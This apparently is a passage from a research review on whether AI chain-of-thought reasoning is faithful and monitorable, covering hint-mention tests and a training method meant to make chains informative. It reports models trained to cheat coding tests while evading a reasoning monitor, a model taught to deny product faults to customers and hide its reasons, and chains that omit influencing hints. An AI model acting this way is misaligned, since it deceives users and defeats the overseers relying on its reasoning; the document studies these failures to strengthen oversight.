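Two findings seem to challenge more directly the idea that reasoning is easier to monitor when a model needs it. Models in the Anthropic study mentioned hints less often on harder questions, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports lower monitorability on harder tasks. But neither finding separates difficulty from the need for reasoning. An exam question can be hard because it requires obscure knowledge rather than many steps, and a model that is unsure of its answer may rely more on a hint.

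Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous acts may take little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will need a chain of thought as models improve. Astra's results without written reasoning suggest that the number of tasks that need one is already falling.

### The case that a chain is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues note that many parts of a network work in parallel and several routes may contribute to one answer, while a chain of thought presents a single sequence of steps. They argue that even a chain meant to be accurate would therefore tend to omit factors that influenced the answer.

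Omissions matter most when people act on the explanation. Suppose a medical model reaches the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the argument but can't tell from it that the model used a method that could fail on an unusual patient.

Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument relied on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

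*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that a chain which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Its main new evidence is how often at least one chain mentions the hint when many are sampled for the same question. With 16 chains and a hint from a professor, the rate was close to 90% for a small Gemma model but under 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or visual markers, sampling more chains made little difference for these small models.

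The 90% figure is less reassuring for a monitor that reads only one chain. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 chains would mention it 89% of the time, but a monitor reading a single chain would find no mention 87% of the time.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They ask only for the causes that matter, not a record of every internal operation.

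Another reply is that overseers don't need a full explanation. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports experiments suggesting that chains might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise found frontier models generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

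The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio signed both papers. Korbak and colleagues need the chain to contain some evidence of misconduct, while Barez and colleagues need it to contain every important cause of the answer, so many chains could meet the first standard but not the second. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep using chains for monitoring, and Korbak and colleagues accept that chains don't fully describe a model's reasoning.

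### Training chains to be informative

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) try to improve chains by rewarding the model when its chains predict what it will do. For each question, the model writes several chains and outputs. The reward is the mutual-information estimate from an earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues, divided by the number of tokens in the output. It is high when an output is much more likely after its own chain than after the other chains for that question. The earlier paper also showed that a chain can share information with the output without being monitorable.

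The new method caps the reward for chains that are already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing what it outputs after a given chain. This discourages the model from earning the reward by giving its chains new private meanings, but doesn't rule this out. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

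Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose chains other training had degraded:

- **Compressed chains.** They had trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly.
- **Hidden cheating.** They had trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to write code that passed the visible tests while evading a monitor of its chain.
- **Concealed defects.** Another copy of GPT-OSS-120B had learned from invented documents to deny product faults to customers and to obscure its reasons.

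| Degraded model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed chains | Judge's score for clarity and coverage, out of 4 | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Hidden cheating | Solutions that cheat | 86% | 27% |
| Hidden cheating | Cheating that the monitor catches | 1% | 37% |
| Concealed defects | Replies that deny a fault | 56% | 25% |
| Concealed defects | Denials that the monitor catches | 40% | 93% |

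The model scored 3.79 before compression, so it regained a little over half of a small loss on these graduate-level science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it regained only 24% of the loss.

The gains were larger for the other two models. Multiplying the rates in the table shows that denials the monitor missed fell from about a third of replies to under 2%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of solutions to 17%.

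Much of this improvement came from better behaviour. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where a model does the same thing but exposes its strategy, from replacement, where it does something else. When they swapped chains between the old and new coding models, they found that correct code became more common mainly because of the new chains, which would also have led the old model to correct code. The monitor also caught more of the remaining cheating, which is consistent with revelation, but those cases may have been easier to spot.

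### Did dependence and truthfulness rise together?

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the chains also mattered more to the answers by looking for stretches of reasoning that changed the probability of the chain's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows the share of chains with at least one such stretch. For the science questions, it gives a range that covers two strengths of the limit on changed outputs.

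| Questions and starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Science, compressed GPT-OSS-120B | 37% | 41–42% |
| Science, ordinary GPT-OSS-120B | 42% | 43–46% |
| Ethical judgements, GPT-OSS-20B | 15% | 18% |
| The same judgements, with a cue towards answer B | 24% | 32% |

Every comparison goes in the expected direction, but always with overlapping error ranges. The chains also grew longer, about doubling in length on the ethical judgements, which gave more chances for an influential stretch to appear. Any rise in dependence was therefore small, and most chains still had no stretch that passed the threshold.

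These figures don't show that the chains became more truthful about what caused the answers. The test counts a biased argument that moves the answer just as much as an honest one, so the hint-driven sentences in Macar and colleagues' experiment could pass it. When cued towards B, the model chose B about as often after training as before, even though more of its chains contained a passage that influenced the answer. The reward doesn't distinguish biased arguments from honest ones either, since a firm rationalisation for B predicts B very well. Anwar and colleagues claim only that the chain carries a usable signal about what the model will do.

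Anthropic's researchers came closer to testing the link by training Claude on hard maths and coding problems, so that it would rely more on its chain, and then checking how often it mentioned hints. The rate initially rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to where it began. The rate levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, even with much more training. Greater reliance may have made the chains somewhat more truthful, but Claude still didn't mention most hints.

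In that experiment, the researchers expected the training to increase reliance on the chain, but their summary reports no measurement of it. The exam questions they used for the hints may also have remained easy enough to answer without a chain. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, higher monitorability often went with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Attention is a crude measure of dependence, but the result suggests that chains can become more informative while the answer depends on them less, which is another reason to measure reliance separately.

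A better test would measure dependence and truthfulness on the same questions. At several points in training, an experimenter could run a necessity test on each question, then add a hint and record whether the chain of thought mentions it. If dependence promotes truthfulness, mentions of the hint should increase most on questions where the answer has come to depend on the chain of thought.
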